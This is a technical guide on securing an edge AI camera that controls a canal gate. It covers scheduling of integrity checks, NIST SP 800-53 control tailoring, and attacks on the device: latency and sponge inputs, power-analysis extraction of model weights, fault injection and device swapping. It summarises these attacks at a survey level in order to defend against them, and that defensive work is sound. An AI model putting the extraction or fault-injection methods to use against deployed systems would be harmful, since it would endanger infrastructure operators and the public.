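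Some systems remain safe if a task misses no more than m deadlines in any k consecutive runs. *REPOSE* (Banerjee and Hasan, 2026) presents a recovery method for these systems. When a monitor flags a task as abnormal, the method calculates how much delay the system can tolerate, then clears the task's resources, restarts the task or does both. At 80% processor load, the feasibility overhead was 0.06%, compared with 29% when the system could not miss any deadlines.

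That result depends on Banerjee and Hasan's assumptions that the monitor works correctly and that tasks keep no data from earlier runs. Those assumptions may not hold at the canal. For example, a gate-control task that counts clear images before it lets the gate move again would lose its count in a restart. The agency would also have to test the real motor to learn how many misses it tolerates. If the motor could tolerate three misses in any 25 runs of gate control, even the uninterruptible check would be acceptable.

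A regular schedule also helps an attacker, who could learn from the chip's power draw when the next check is due. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that hiding a schedule with random delays can cause missed deadlines. The gate detector can avoid this by randomly delaying only the integrity check. With a delay of up to 400 ms, the check still finishes within 488 ms, and gate control never waits more than 5 ms for it.

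### Security code that cannot be interrupted

Splitting a memory check into pieces weakens it, because malware that runs between two pieces can move into memory that the device has already checked. Designers therefore often make such checks uninterruptible and run them in a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that isolates security code from everything else.

Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2026) measured the consequences on Arm Cortex-M33 microcontrollers with two common real-time operating systems in *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing*. Attestation, which measures the device's software to prove what the device is running, caused 202 to 238 ms of lost time for 256 KB of flash. Installing a 128 KB patch caused a loss of about 2.9 seconds. A pause that long on the gate detector would span 290 runs of gate control.

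The operating system's clock also falls behind when interrupts are off, because it counts regular timer signals called ticks and the hardware can hold only one pending tick. Suppose the gate detector has a 1 ms tick and turns off the timer interrupt during its 30 ms check. Its clock would lose 29 ticks twice a second, or about 84 minutes a day. Splitting the check into 5 ms pieces would only reduce the loss to about 69 minutes. Log timestamps would be wrong, and timeouts would last longer than the agency intended. Each piece should therefore block other tasks but leave the timer interrupt on.

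Very short checks have a similar effect if they run often enough. Control-flow checks verify that a program follows only permitted paths. In tests by Joia Neto and colleagues, these checks added delay steadily as the program ran, and added more in programs with many branches. Checking every memory access added even more delay. In a motor-control experiment, a security service that ran every 10 ms took only 0.1 ms each time, but the mean speed error rose from 1.07 to 4.11 radians per second. In another experiment, a single 19 ms pause made a position controller miss one run and caused a deviation of up to 3.2 degrees.

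The protected code corrected the clock by counting ticks and reporting them to the operating system. This took 120 to 172 processor cycles per tick on average and kept the clock accurate to within one tick. The correction cannot recover the gate-control runs that the pause prevented, so the agency still has to calculate response times.

At the canal, the agency could use both kinds of check. The short checks would run continuously, covering pieces of the model in an unpredictable order. An uninterrupted check of the entire model, which takes about 1.1 seconds, would run at startup and when the gate is at rest. Malware could still evade the short checks while the gate is moving, and the plan should record that risk.

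Hardware accelerators can cause blocking too, because some cannot pause a job once it has started. If the integrity check occupied a shared cryptographic engine for 30 ms and gate control needed the same engine to verify a stop command, gate control would again take 32 ms. *MESC* (2024), which analyses systems with different kinds of processor, includes both such blocking and the time needed to switch between tasks in its response-time calculation. A simple remedy at the canal would be to split the engine's work into short jobs, as the scheduler does for the processor.

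### Inputs that slow the model or drain the battery

An attacker can also cause a missed deadline by slowing inference. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that do this, sometimes without changing the model's answer. Most exploit a step whose workload depends on the content of the input. For example, many object detectors propose a large number of boxes and then remove duplicates, so a pattern that produces thousands of false boxes creates extra work.

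The measured effects vary widely:

| Attack | Target | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| SlowTrack | Software that follows objects between images | 3.27 ms rose to 139.90 ms on an embedded board |
| SlowPerception, with a projector | Driving software that detects and follows objects | Average delay of 2.5 seconds |
| DeepSloth | A model split between a device and the cloud | Average of 0.5 ms or 7.4 ms, depending on the test data, rose to about 11 ms |
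| Sponge examples | Image classifiers | At most about 3% more energy in a later study |
| Sponge poisoning, through training data | Models on simulated energy-saving chips | Up to 57% more energy |

Gu and colleagues also report strong evidence that the threat is limited in practice. An independent evaluation of four attacks on duplicate removal found that they did not transfer between versions or sizes of the YOLO object detector. On GPUs, the attacks could not produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. Slower processors offer less protection. On CPUs, one older YOLO version allowed enough boxes for an attack to reach a two-second threshold.

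A slowdown in one stage causes a missed deadline only if it is large enough. Gu and colleagues give this threshold for the slowdown factor:

1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Here T is the normal time for the whole process, D is the deadline and f is the attacked stage's share of T. For the gate detector, T is 57 ms, D is 100 ms and f is 40/57, so inference would have to take about 2.1 times as long as normal to use up the time before the deadline. Response-time analysis gives a stricter limit of about 1.9 times, or 75 ms of inference, because gate control interrupts a longer inference more often.

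If inference took 75 ms, the three tasks would need 101% of the processor, and the integrity check, which has the lowest priority, would fall behind first. An attacker could therefore weaken the check on the model without making any inference result late.

The best defence for the gate detector is a model that does the same amount of computation for every image. A plain classifier that returns one score comes close, because it has no boxes to sort or objects to track. The agency should avoid early-exit models, which stop once their confidence score is high enough, because an attacker can keep the score low and force them to run in full. In one test, detectors with a fixed number of output slots took almost exactly as long under attack as before, but the tracking software that processed their output slowed down.

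If the agency later needs a model that counts boats, it should limit the number of boxes before the compute-heavy step. Limiting the final list of objects is too late because the processor has already done the work. The TrackShield defence limits the objects that enter each matching step, and these limits alone cut SlowTrack's 139.90 ms to 12.62 ms. Any such limit can discard real boats in a crowded scene. TrackShield's evaluation also did not include attackers who adapted to it.

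Training can also help. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) presents a training method for object detectors on edge devices. Gu and colleagues report that it raised processing speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second on an embedded board.

These measures belong under SC-5 (denial-of-service protection), which is already in the baseline. The agency can extend its SC-5 entry to cover slow inference as well as junk radio traffic, and limit each image to 60 ms of processor time. NIST notes that OT equipment can be more susceptible to denial of service because of its deadlines. SC-6 (resource availability) is not in any of the security baselines, but it covers allocating resources by priority or quota, so it suits the task priorities.

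When inference exceeds the limit, the device stops it and enters the fallback state. The OT overlay already adds SI-17 and SC-24, the two controls that define this state, to the moderate baseline. The limit guarantees time for the other tasks, but an attacker who can make inference exceed it can stop the gate.

The energy budget also needs a worst-case figure. The earlier estimate of about 2 Wh a day assumes that the processor never sleeps, so longer inference cannot push energy use above it. If engineers chose a smaller battery because the processor is idle 34% of the time, an attack that kept it busy could use about 50% more energy than they had planned for.

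### Controls that can block an urgent action

Some controls take almost no processor time but can keep a person from acting:

| Control | Urgent action at risk | Compensating control | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-11 (device lock) | Stopping the gate from a locked console | A stop button that needs no login, in a room with its own access control, PE-3(1) | Anyone in the room can stop the gate, and the log cannot identify them |
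| AC-7 (unsuccessful logon attempts) | Taking manual control after several wrong codes | A sealed override key whose use is logged, AC-3(10) | A thief with the key needs no code |
| SC-7(18) (fail secure), if it blocks all traffic | Sending an alarm or a remote stop command | A second communications path, SC-47 | An attacker has a second path to try |
| SI-2 (flaw remediation) | Moving the gate during an update | A filter that rejects malformed messages, SC-7(17), until the gate can rest | The flaw stays open to anyone who gets around the filter |

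**Device lock.** The agency dropped AC-11 for the detector, which has no display, but the headquarters console still needs it. An operator who sees a swimmer on a camera should not have to type a password before sending the stop command. AC-14 lets the agency list actions that need no login, and the stop command could be the only one listed. The operator would still have to unlock the console to move the gate, change settings or load a model. CSF Tools reproduces a warning that a device lock does not replace logging out at the end of the day.

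Unattended sites need a different safeguard. Dale Peterson's *week 35 cyber security at unmanned sites* (2025) recommends an idle timeout, because a technician may otherwise leave a session open until the next visit, weeks or months later. Peterson considers the exact interval much less important than having a timeout. At the canal, 15 minutes would be reasonable, but the timer should pause while a technician is moving the gate by hand.

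**Failed logins.** The one-minute delay chosen for the service port is less disruptive than a lockout. Aerospace Corporation's *AC-7* shows that the control also permits notifying an administrator or taking another action the organization defines. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-7* explains that automatic lockouts are usually temporary because they can cause denial of service. A short delay can too, since someone who keeps entering wrong codes can keep the login closed. The service port and the radio should therefore count failures separately, so that nobody can block a technician at the port by entering wrong codes over the radio.

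NIST suggests recording failed logins and raising an alarm as a compensating control for AC-7. That alone would be weak protection at the canal, because an attacker could keep guessing at full speed until a technician arrived. The agency should keep the delay and use the override key only for manual control, not for settings or updates.

**Automatic isolation.** Cutting a suspicious connection, a sensible response for an office computer, would also cut off alarms and stop commands at the canal. NIST lets the organization choose whether a failed boundary device permits or blocks all communication, and advises that disconnecting remote access should not affect operations. For malware tools, it suggests notification rather than quarantine. If the agency chooses to block traffic, the second path could be a mobile modem that has its own key and carries only alarms and authenticated stop commands.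 An attacker who stole that key could stop the gate but not move it or change the model.

**Patching during operation.** The detector can download an update into its spare slot while it runs, but writing the update may interfere with gate control. On many microcontrollers, the processor cannot read flash while a block is being erased, which can take tens of milliseconds. Writing a new model requires erasing 275 blocks of 4 KB each, and any of these erasures could make gate control miss its deadline. To avoid this, the agency could buy a chip with two independent flash banks, run gate control from RAM, or write updates only when the gate is at rest. The restart then takes a few seconds, during which nothing controls the gate.

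In a wet season, the gate may have to stay ready for weeks. NIST accepts that an organization sometimes has to leave a known flaw unpatched because installing the patch would require an unacceptable shutdown. A filter on the gateway can reject messages that exploit the flaw, but only those that pass through it. The agency should also turn off the vulnerable function if the gate can work without it, and set a deadline for installing the patch so that a busy gate does not stay unpatched all year.

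## Controls for devices an attacker can touch

Signed updates, encrypted messages and the login delay work only while the attacker cannot get inside the chip that enforces them. A locked door and a guard make that a reasonable assumption in an office. The assumption is weaker for the gate detector, which sits in a metal cabinet beside a public canal and whose nearest technician may be 90 minutes away.

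### The PE family outdoors

The Physical and Environmental Protection (PE) family covers locks, guards, power and fire, mostly for buildings. PE-6 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* requires an organization to monitor access to the facility that houses the system. According to the catalogue's notes, the controls for emergency lighting, fire, temperature and water damage apply primarily to places with a lot of equipment, such as data centres.

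The moderate baseline contains 18 PE entries. The agency could sort them like this:

| Result | Entries | At the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | PE-1, PE-2 | The physical security policy and a list of people who may open the cabinet |
| Apply | PE-4, PE-9 | Conduit around the camera, motor and power cables |
| Apply | PE-10, PE-11 | A switch that cuts the motor's power, and the battery |
| Apply | PE-16 | A record of parts that technicians bring and remove |
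| Do not apply | PE-5, PE-12, PE-15, PE-17 | The cabinet has no screen, evacuation route or water pipes, and nobody works there remotely |
| Need a substitute | PE-3 | A lockable steel casing, PE-3(4), instead of a guarded entrance |
| Need a substitute | PE-6, PE-6(1) | A door contact and a radio alarm instead of patrols and video |
| Need a substitute | PE-8 | A log of door openings, matched to work orders, instead of a visitor book |
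| Need a substitute | PE-13, PE-13(1), PE-14 | Vents and a temperature alarm instead of sprinklers and air conditioning |

PE-10 (emergency shutoff) applies to a motor-driven gate because NIST mentions areas with computer-controlled machinery, but it is easy to misclassify because NIST associates it mainly with data centres. PE-15 (water damage protection) requires shutoff valves for leaking pipes, so it does not address flooding from a canal, even though it sounds essential there. PE-23 (facility location) covers floods and gives the agency a reason to mount the cabinet above flood level, although it is in none of the security baselines.

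The agency should keep PE-4 (access control for transmission) because the camera's cable carries the images that control the gate, and the catalogue's own explanation of PE-4 mentions physical tampering. The detector's low confidentiality rating is not enough reason to remove the control, even though NIST lists it among those that support only confidentiality.

A door alarm does not stop an intruder, so if a technician needs 90 minutes to arrive, the protection inside the cabinet has to last at least that long. It has to last much longer if the thief takes the detector away.

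### Reading memory and debug ports

The easiest way to steal the model is through the debug port. Most microcontrollers have one, and engineers need it during development to read memory, pause the program and load new firmware. If the agency leaves it open, anyone with the right cable can copy all 4 MB of flash, including the firmware, the model and any keys stored with them. At an assumed 500 KB a second, this takes about eight seconds.

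Closing the port does not protect a separate flash chip, because a thief can remove the chip and read it in another device. The agency should buy a processor with built-in flash or encrypt the flash contents, and preferably do both.

Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* distinguishes theft of stored files and keys from theft while a compromised process holds them decrypted. Encrypted flash protects only against the first, because the detector must decrypt the model to run it.

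### Inferring the model from power or emissions

A chip's power draw depends slightly on the data it is processing. In correlation power analysis, an attacker makes recordings of the draw, called traces, while the chip works on known inputs. For each guess at a secret value, the attacker calculates how the draw would vary if the guess were right, then keeps the guess that best fits the traces. Researchers developed the method to recover encryption keys and later applied it to AI models.

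Early attacks on models recovered only parts of large networks. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) describes work that recovered networks from several microcontrollers by measuring their power draw. It also describes an attack on a highly parallel accelerator that recovered weights from only the first two layers, and only for filters with one input and one output channel.

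A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial Xilinx AI accelerator. The attackers recorded power and electromagnetic signals while the chip processed known inputs. They could tell the layers apart because convolution layers produced repetitive patterns and ReLU, a common activation function, produced sharp spikes. Counting layers is harder on chips that do many operations at once. The gate detector's single core processes one layer at a time, which probably makes it an easier target.

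*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether an attacker could copy a complete trained model this way. The study simulated the leakage instead of measuring it on a device, so the attacker had perfect recordings. The table shows how many traces the attacker needed for a copy about as accurate as the original. The last column assumes an attacker at the canal gets one trace per image, at ten images a second.

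| Target | Traces without noise | Time at the canal |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 8 layers | 5,000 | 8 minutes |
| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 | 33 minutes |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | more than 200,000 | more than 5.5 hours |

Real recordings contain noise, and even a small amount could multiply the number of traces needed by 100, turning the eight minutes into about 14 hours. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces, which would take over 11 days to record at the canal. An attacker there is therefore unlikely to finish before a technician arrives, but a thief who takes the detector away has no such time limit.

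These figures may understate the risk to the gate detector. Qaiss and colleagues give two reasons why models are hard to extract. The first is that rounding in floating-point arithmetic makes different weights look alike, but the detector's quantized model uses integers and so loses some of that protection. The second is that data vary less in deeper layers, which leaves the attacker with less to compare. That should still hold at the canal, but the team found that realistic inputs reduce this problem for the attacker, who could get them by photographing boats.

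The agency also started from a public model. *Kraken* (2026) points out that an attacker who has the public version needs to extract only the weights that the owner changed. If the agency retrained only the last layer to save radio time, the secret part of the model would shrink from 1,100 KB to 20 KB. The attacker would also know every earlier layer, which removes one of the main difficulties in extracting a deep layer. Small updates are still useful, but the agency should not count on a lightly retrained model staying secret.

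*Kraken* also reports what it describes as the first electromagnetic analysis of a language model in the far field, meaning beyond the chip's immediate surroundings. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) concerns the recovery of users' prompts and the model's output, rather than the model itself. That would be serious for a voice assistant but matters little for a camera on a public canal.

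The encryption key may be the weakest point. In the same noise-free simulation, Qaiss and colleagues needed fewer than ten traces to recover a complete AES key, compared with 5,000 for the smallest model. The detector decrypts 704,000 AES blocks a second, so an attacker would have plenty of operations to measure. A thief with the encrypted flash could attack the decryption hardware, recover the key and read every weight exactly. The agency should therefore ask for a decryption engine with tested protection against side channels, which a certificate that marks non-invasive security "N/A" does not demonstrate.

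### Inducing faults in weights or computation

A brief drop in supply voltage, a strong electromagnetic pulse or a laser can make a chip skip an instruction or change a stored bit. The effect of a changed bit depends on its position. In the usual encoding for 8-bit integers, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 5 turns it into 4, while flipping the highest bit turns it into −123. The second change could distort the model's result, although many of the model's roughly 1.1 million weights probably have little influence.

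Earlier research mostly concerned larger computers. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) includes Rowhammer among 11 major attacks on AI and notes that it is absent from ATLAS. In this attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Rowhammer affects DRAM, the kind of memory on a Linux board. Microcontrollers usually use SRAM instead, so an attacker at the canal would be more likely to disturb the power supply.

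Attackers can also inject faults into the code that runs the model. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on side-channel protection for small AI accelerators, cites *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, which injects faults into running code to ruin the results of many different models. At the canal, the most valuable targets are single decisions, such as whether to accept a signature or stop the gate, and an attacker can target these without knowing anything about the model.

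The integrity check under SI-7 covers the model in flash but does not detect a fault in RAM. The next piece of the model overwrites the damaged one, so the fault affects only one image. An attacker might have to repeat it 600 times to hide a boat for a whole closing. However, one well-timed fault during the signature check could permanently install a false model.

### The cost of masking and redundancy

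Masking makes power analysis harder by splitting each secret number into random parts. A weight of 5 might become 31 and −26 for one image and −80 and 85 for the next, so neither part reveals the weight. The processor has to multiply and add with both parts, which roughly doubles the work for those steps, and the work for other steps usually grows by more. The intermediate results also need about twice as much RAM.

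Redundancy makes fault attacks harder by running a computation twice and comparing the answers. This roughly doubles the computation time, and an attacker who can cause the same fault in both runs can still avoid detection.

Either measure would raise the detector's inference time from 40 ms to at least 80 ms. Gate control needs 20% of the processor and inference would need 80%, which leaves nothing for the integrity check. Halving the image rate would solve this:

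| Design | Images a second | Processor load | Longest time to stop after one detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 10 | 66% | 174 ms |
| Masking or redundancy | 10 | 106% | fails |
| Masking or redundancy | 5 | 66% | 324 ms |
| Both | 5 | 106% | fails |

A gate moving at 5 cm a second would travel 1.6 cm in 324 ms instead of 0.9 cm, so the agency could use only one of the two. These figures are minimum estimates from a simple calculation, and the engineers would have to measure a real implementation.

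Protecting a few critical operations is a better use of resources than masking the whole model. Checking the signature twice adds a few seconds to each start, and repeating the decision to stop the gate takes microseconds. The agency can also buy decryption hardware with masking, which protects the key without slowing the model. Masking the whole model makes sense only if the weights are valuable enough for an attacker to spend weeks in a laboratory extracting them. Even then, attackers can defeat two-part masking by combining signals from several points in a computation, and *Kraken* introduces such higher-order attacks on neural networks.

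### Replacing the device

Someone could also replace the detector with a lookalike that always reports a clear opening. Control IA-3 (device identification and authentication) requires a device to prove its identity before it connects. NIST allows network addresses as identifiers, but an impostor can copy an address. The detector and headquarters should each prove to the other that it holds a secret key, as IA-3(1) requires.

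A radio check is not enough, because the detector also controls a motor through a cable inside the cabinet. A lookalike could send commands down that cable while headquarters was still trying to identify it. IA-3 covers local connections if the agency selects them, so the motor controller could authenticate the detector too. This would stop a swapped detector, but not somebody who bypassed the controller and powered the motor directly.

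That limit applies to every measure here. An attacker with tools and an hour can probably move this one gate regardless of what the detector does. Tamper controls are worth their cost mainly because they stop the attacker from taking keys, models or working forgeries to the other gates.

### Tamper controls in the baselines

SP 800-53 has controls for all four kinds of attack, but many of them are outside the moderate baseline:

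| Control | Use at the canal | Security baselines |
|---|---|---|
| PE-3(5), tamper protection | Seals, coatings and sensors on the circuit board | none |
| SR-9, tamper resistance and detection | A programme that covers the detector from purchase to disposal | high |
| SR-10, inspection | A check of the board at each visit | low, moderate, high |
| SR-11, component authenticity | Genuine spare parts | low, moderate, high |
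| SC-41, port and device access | A disabled debug port | none |
| SC-51, hardware-based protection | A boot loader that software cannot overwrite | none |
| IA-3, device identity | Proof that the detector is genuine | moderate, high |
| IA-3(4), device attestation | Proof of what the detector is running | none |
| SC-12, key management | Creation, storage, replacement and destruction of keys | low, moderate, high |
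| SI-7(9), boot verification | A check before the firmware starts | none |
| SC-28(1), encrypted storage | An unreadable model in flash | moderate, high |
| SC-28(3), protected key storage | Keys in a separate, hardened chip | none |
| PE-19, information leakage | Shielding against electromagnetic leakage | none |

The moderate baseline does not include tamper resistance. SR-9 is only in the high baseline, and PE-3(5) is in no security baseline. A moderate-impact device gets an intrusion alarm at its location and inspections that may reveal tampering afterwards, but its hardware does not have to resist or detect tampering. These allocations are still current because NIST (2025) left the baselines unchanged when it issued release 5.2.0 of the catalogue in August 2025.

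The agency should add every missing control in the table except PE-19, which covers electromagnetic leakage. NIST bases the choice of PE-19 partly on the confidentiality rating, which is low here, and a thief who steals the detector can remove any shielding. The agency can record the leakage in its plan as an accepted risk.

Some of the additions need careful wording. SC-51 requires hardware write protection that authorized staff can switch off only by hand. Applying it to all the flash would block updates by radio, so the agency should apply it only to the 64 KB boot loader. Under SC-41, permanently disabling the debug port also prevents the agency from using it to diagnose a failed detector. A port that opens only with a secret unique to that detector is more convenient, but an attacker could try to unlock it. For SR-10, the agency could require an inspection at every visit and after the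 door is opened without a matching work order.

NIST calls a group of controls that reinforce one another a capability, and gives tamper detection on a cryptographic module as an example. Each control in this section is weak alone, so the authorizing official could judge them together by whether opening a cabinet gives an attacker anything that works at another gate.

### How a secure element protects keys

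A secure element is a small chip that stores keys and uses them internally, with defences against probing and faults. On the gate detector it could work like this:

1. At the agency's office, the chip receives a key that no other detector has.
2. Engineers pair the chip with the detector's processor, so that it refuses to work on another board.
3. To send an alarm, the processor passes the message to the chip.
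4. The chip computes the authentication code and returns it, but never releases the key.
5. At startup, the chip sends the model's key over an encrypted connection to the decryption engine in the processor.

The last step is necessary because the secure element is too slow to decrypt the model. Once the model's key leaves the secure element, a thief can attack it in the processor.

The radio key stays inside the chip, but an attacker who controls the firmware can make the chip authenticate a false message without extracting the key. The chip cannot check whether the message is true. This works only while the attacker has the chip and headquarters still accepts its key, so it is much less damaging than a copied key that the attacker can use anywhere.

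### How attestation works

Attestation lets headquarters check what a detector is running. The write-protected boot loader has to take the first measurement, because firmware that an attacker has altered could report the expected measurement.

1. At startup, the boot loader computes the hashes of the firmware and the model.
2. It passes them to the secure element, which accepts them only once per restart.
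3. Headquarters sends a random number.
4. The secure element combines the random number, the hashes and its own key into an authentication code.
5. Headquarters does the same calculation with the hashes it expects and compares the results.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Exchanging 16 bytes in each direction takes about a quarter of a second on the radio, not counting headers.

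IA-3(4) covers this method. NIST warns that updates must go through configuration management so that they do not disrupt identification. At the canal, headquarters would need the new hashes before a detector restarted with a new model. Otherwise, headquarters would treat a successful update as an intrusion.

Microsoft recommends releasing models and keys only to a system that has passed attestation, and treating the release as a lease that expires unless the system provides fresh evidence. The detector could hold its model key only in RAM and ask headquarters for it after every restart. A thief who cut the power would leave with an unreadable model. But if lightning knocked out the power and the radio during a flood, the detector couldn't retrieve its key and would be useless when the agency needed it most. With a moderate availability rating, the agency should keep the model key in the cabinet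 and use leases for less urgent things, such as permission to receive the next update.

Attestation shows only what the boot loader measured, so it does not reveal code injected later, a covered lens or a wire soldered to the motor. An attacker who broke the pairing could also connect the genuine secure element to another processor and feed it the expected hashes. A secure element built into the processor makes this attack much harder.

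### How key erasure works

Erasing the model itself would be too slow. It occupies 275 blocks of flash, and at an assumed 30 ms each they would take about eight seconds to erase. If the model is encrypted, the detector can make it unreadable by destroying a 32-byte key:

1. The key sits in a small memory with its own backup cell.
2. A sealed inner box contains the circuit board, with a mesh of fine wires and a light sensor.
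3. If the mesh breaks or light enters, a circuit wipes the model key immediately, without waiting for the processor.
4. The detector stops the gate and sends an alarm, which takes about 0.7 seconds.
5. It then wipes the radio key, which it needed to authenticate the alarm.

Opening the outer door should only trigger an alarm. If it also erased the cryptographic keys, a technician could disable the gate by accident. A vandal could still force the gate into manual control by breaking the inner box, but smashing the equipment with a hammer would have the same effect. After an erasure, somebody has to bring new keys to the canal, so the emergency plan should allow for the 90-minute journey.

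Erasure does not stop an attacker who gets past the sensors or measures the device without opening the inner box. If the backup cell runs flat during a power failure, the keys are lost without any attack, so technicians should replace the cell on schedule. When the device erases its stored keys, it must also clear the copies of the key and the model in the decryption engine and RAM at the same moment, or the attacker could read what remains.

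### One key for a hundred gates

Suppose the agency has 100 gates and gives every detector the same radio key. A thief who extracts the key from the most remote cabinet can send valid stop commands to all 100 gates and forge reports from any of them. The agency would have to replace the key at every gate. At two gates a day, that would take 50 working days, and the stolen key would keep working at each gate until technicians reached it.

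Sharing a key also makes a successful theft much more likely. If each cabinet has a 1% chance of losing its key in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If the detectors share a key, that is the yearly chance of losing control over the whole network's messages. If each has its own, the agency should expect to lose about one key a year, which headquarters can cancel the same day.

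Individual keys need little storage. Headquarters could keep 100 random keys of 32 bytes, which take up about 3 KB. It could also calculate each detector's key from a master key and a serial number:

detector key = F(master key, serial number)

The master key never goes to the canal. F is a one-way function, so a thief who has one detector's key and knows every serial number cannot work out the master key or any other detector's key.

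Broadcast updates still need a common decryption key, but it can be temporary. The agency can encrypt each new model with a fresh key and send that key to every detector separately, protected by the detector's own key. Each key message takes 52 bytes, including the authentication code and counter, so sending all 100 adds only about 42 seconds to a 2.5-hour broadcast. If a detector goes missing, headquarters does not send it the next key, so a thief cannot read the new model.

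Individual keys do not protect a model that the thief has already decrypted. Only different models at different gates would limit that loss.

The six-digit service-port code and any password set by the manufacturer should also differ from gate to gate. IA-5(5), which is in none of the security baselines, requires developers and installers to provide unique credentials or change the defaults before delivery. NIST notes that this typically does not apply to makers of off-the-shelf products, so the agency should write the requirement into its purchase contract. The cabinets may also all open with the same metal key. PE-3 requires the agency to keep an inventory of such keys and change the locks when one goes missing, which is expensive if one key fits 100 doors.

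The public key used to check updates can safely be the same on every device, but the private signing key and the master key remain fleet-wide secrets. The agency should keep both in hardened, validated hardware at headquarters, require two people for any use of them, and never load either onto a technician's laptop.

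## A complete tailored control set for one device

The canal agency has made most of its decisions one at a time. Putting them in one table makes it easier to see where two controls rely on the same replacement or where a later decision has undone an earlier one.

A security plan covers everything inside an authorization boundary, meaning the equipment that one official authorizes as a unit. In this example, the boundary contains the detector, its cabinet and the operators' console at headquarters, and the console runs only the gate software. The gateway at the far end of the radio link belongs to the headquarters network, which has its own plan.

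### The control table

This illustrative table shows 22 of the roughly 300 entries the full plan would need. The baseline statuses come from SP 800-53B, which lists them by control family. Everything else is invented for the example.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | Tailoring action | Value or substitute | Reason | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS-3, personnel screening | Yes | Inherit | Personnel office | It already screens all technicians | A screened technician can still misuse access |
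| AU-11, log retention | Yes | Inherit | Headquarters log server, for the period in the records policy | The detector holds only 30 days | An attacker destroys records before transfer |
| SC-7(7), split tunnelling | Yes | Scope out | None | The detector has one link | None unless the agency adds a link |
| SC-21, secure name lookup | Yes | Scope out | None | The radio address is fixed | None while it stays fixed |
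| SI-8, spam protection | Yes | Scope out | None | Neither the detector nor the console receives email | None while that holds |
| AC-11, device lock | Yes | Compensate for the stop command | PE-3(1), a control room with its own locked door | Unlocking the console would delay a stop | Anyone in the room can stop the gate |
| CM-8(3), detecting unauthorized components | Yes | Compensate | PE-3(5), a sealed inner box | Software cannot see a board clipped to the circuits | Devices attached outside the box |
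| SI-2, flaw remediation | Yes | Compensate in the wet season | SC-7(17), a message filter, for at most 60 days | The gate cannot stop for a restart | The flaw stays open to anyone who gets around the filter |
| SI-3, malicious code protection | Yes | Compensate | CM-14, signed components | A scanner does not fit in memory | Code injected into RAM |
| AC-7, failed logins | Yes | Set value | One-minute delay after five wrong codes | A lockout could shut out technicians in a flood | 0.24% chance of a correct guess in eight hours |
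| AU-4, log storage | Yes | Set value | 30 days at 200 records a day | 380 KB of flash is available | Radio failure for more than 30 days |
| SC-8(1), encrypted transmission | Yes | Set value | Prevent disclosure and detect changes | The link carries commands and models | Jamming |
| SC-28(1), encrypted storage | Yes | Set value | Model, keys, settings and log | A thief can take the device away | Key recovery through a side channel |
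| SI-7(1), integrity checks | Yes | Set value | At startup, at rest and in pieces while the gate moves | A long check would delay gate control | Malware that moves between pieces |
| SI-10, input validation | Yes | Set value | Reject blank, dazzled or frozen images | A damaged picture can hide a boat | A painted pattern passes |
| SC-4, shared resources | Yes | Narrow | Keys and model, but not images | Anyone can see the scene | The model is readable in RAM while it runs |
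| PE-3(5), tamper protection | No | Add | Mesh, light sensor and key erasure | Physical exposure; AML.T0044 | Measurements from outside the box |
| SR-9, tamper programme | No, high only | Add | Checks from purchase to disposal | Physical exposure | Tampering that leaves no trace |
| SC-28(3), protected keys | No | Add | Secure element | Physical exposure; AML.T0044 | Altered firmware can still use the keys |
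| IA-3(4), attestation | No | Add | Hash comparison after each restart | AML.T0018 | Code injected after startup |
| SI-15, output filtering | No | Add | Two detections in three images; the model can never start the gate | AML.T0015 | A steady false "clear" |
| SI-22, information diversity | No | Add | Light beam; either sensor stops the gate | AML.T0015 | More false stops |

The OT overlay adds none of the last six controls at moderate impact. It does add SC-41, which covers the disabled debug port, and PE-6(4), which covers the alarm on the cabinet door, so the agency already has both.

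The agency replaced CM-8(3) with a sealed box, which an attacker has to open to attach a board inside. The agency first considered comparing the circuit board with a photograph, but SR-10 already requires inspections and is in all three baselines. The sealed box adds protection that the baseline does not provide, and none of the other three replacements is in the moderate baseline either.

For SI-2, the agency uses the message filter only in the wet season. NIST allows a tailoring decision to depend on timing and conditions, so the agency can return to the ordinary requirement when the gate can sit idle. NIST describes a NASA incident that shows the danger of patching at the wrong moment. A security patch and the restart that followed stopped the software controlling a large engineering oven. The resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware and went unnoticed for 3.5 hours because the restart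 had also impeded the alarm.

Attackers have also broken into water systems by radio and over networks. In 2000, a man rejected for a job by an Australian local government used a radio transmitter to break into its sewage controls as many as 46 times, releasing about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage. In 2013, an intruder gained remote access to the computer for a dam in Rye, New York, and could see the status of its sluice gate, but could not move the gate because staff had disconnected its control for maintenance. An agency that wanted to weaken SC-8(1) on the canal's radio link would have to explain why neither case applied.

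### Three entries as they would stand in the plan

*Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) recently replaced NIST's 2006 guide to writing security plans. It covers separate plans for security, privacy and the supply chain. In its announcement, *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, NIST encourages agencies to keep plans as machine-readable data and offers outlines to those that still use documents.

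Agencies can choose their own layout. The Department of Agriculture's *System Security Plan* template has three boxes for each requirement: implemented, planned and not applicable. Compensating measures go in the text below. An agency using such a form should start that text with the word "compensated", because the boxes don't show it.

The AC-11 entry records the reasons and the remaining risk, as NIST requires for any compensating control:

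| Field | Invented entry for AC-11, device lock |
|---|---|
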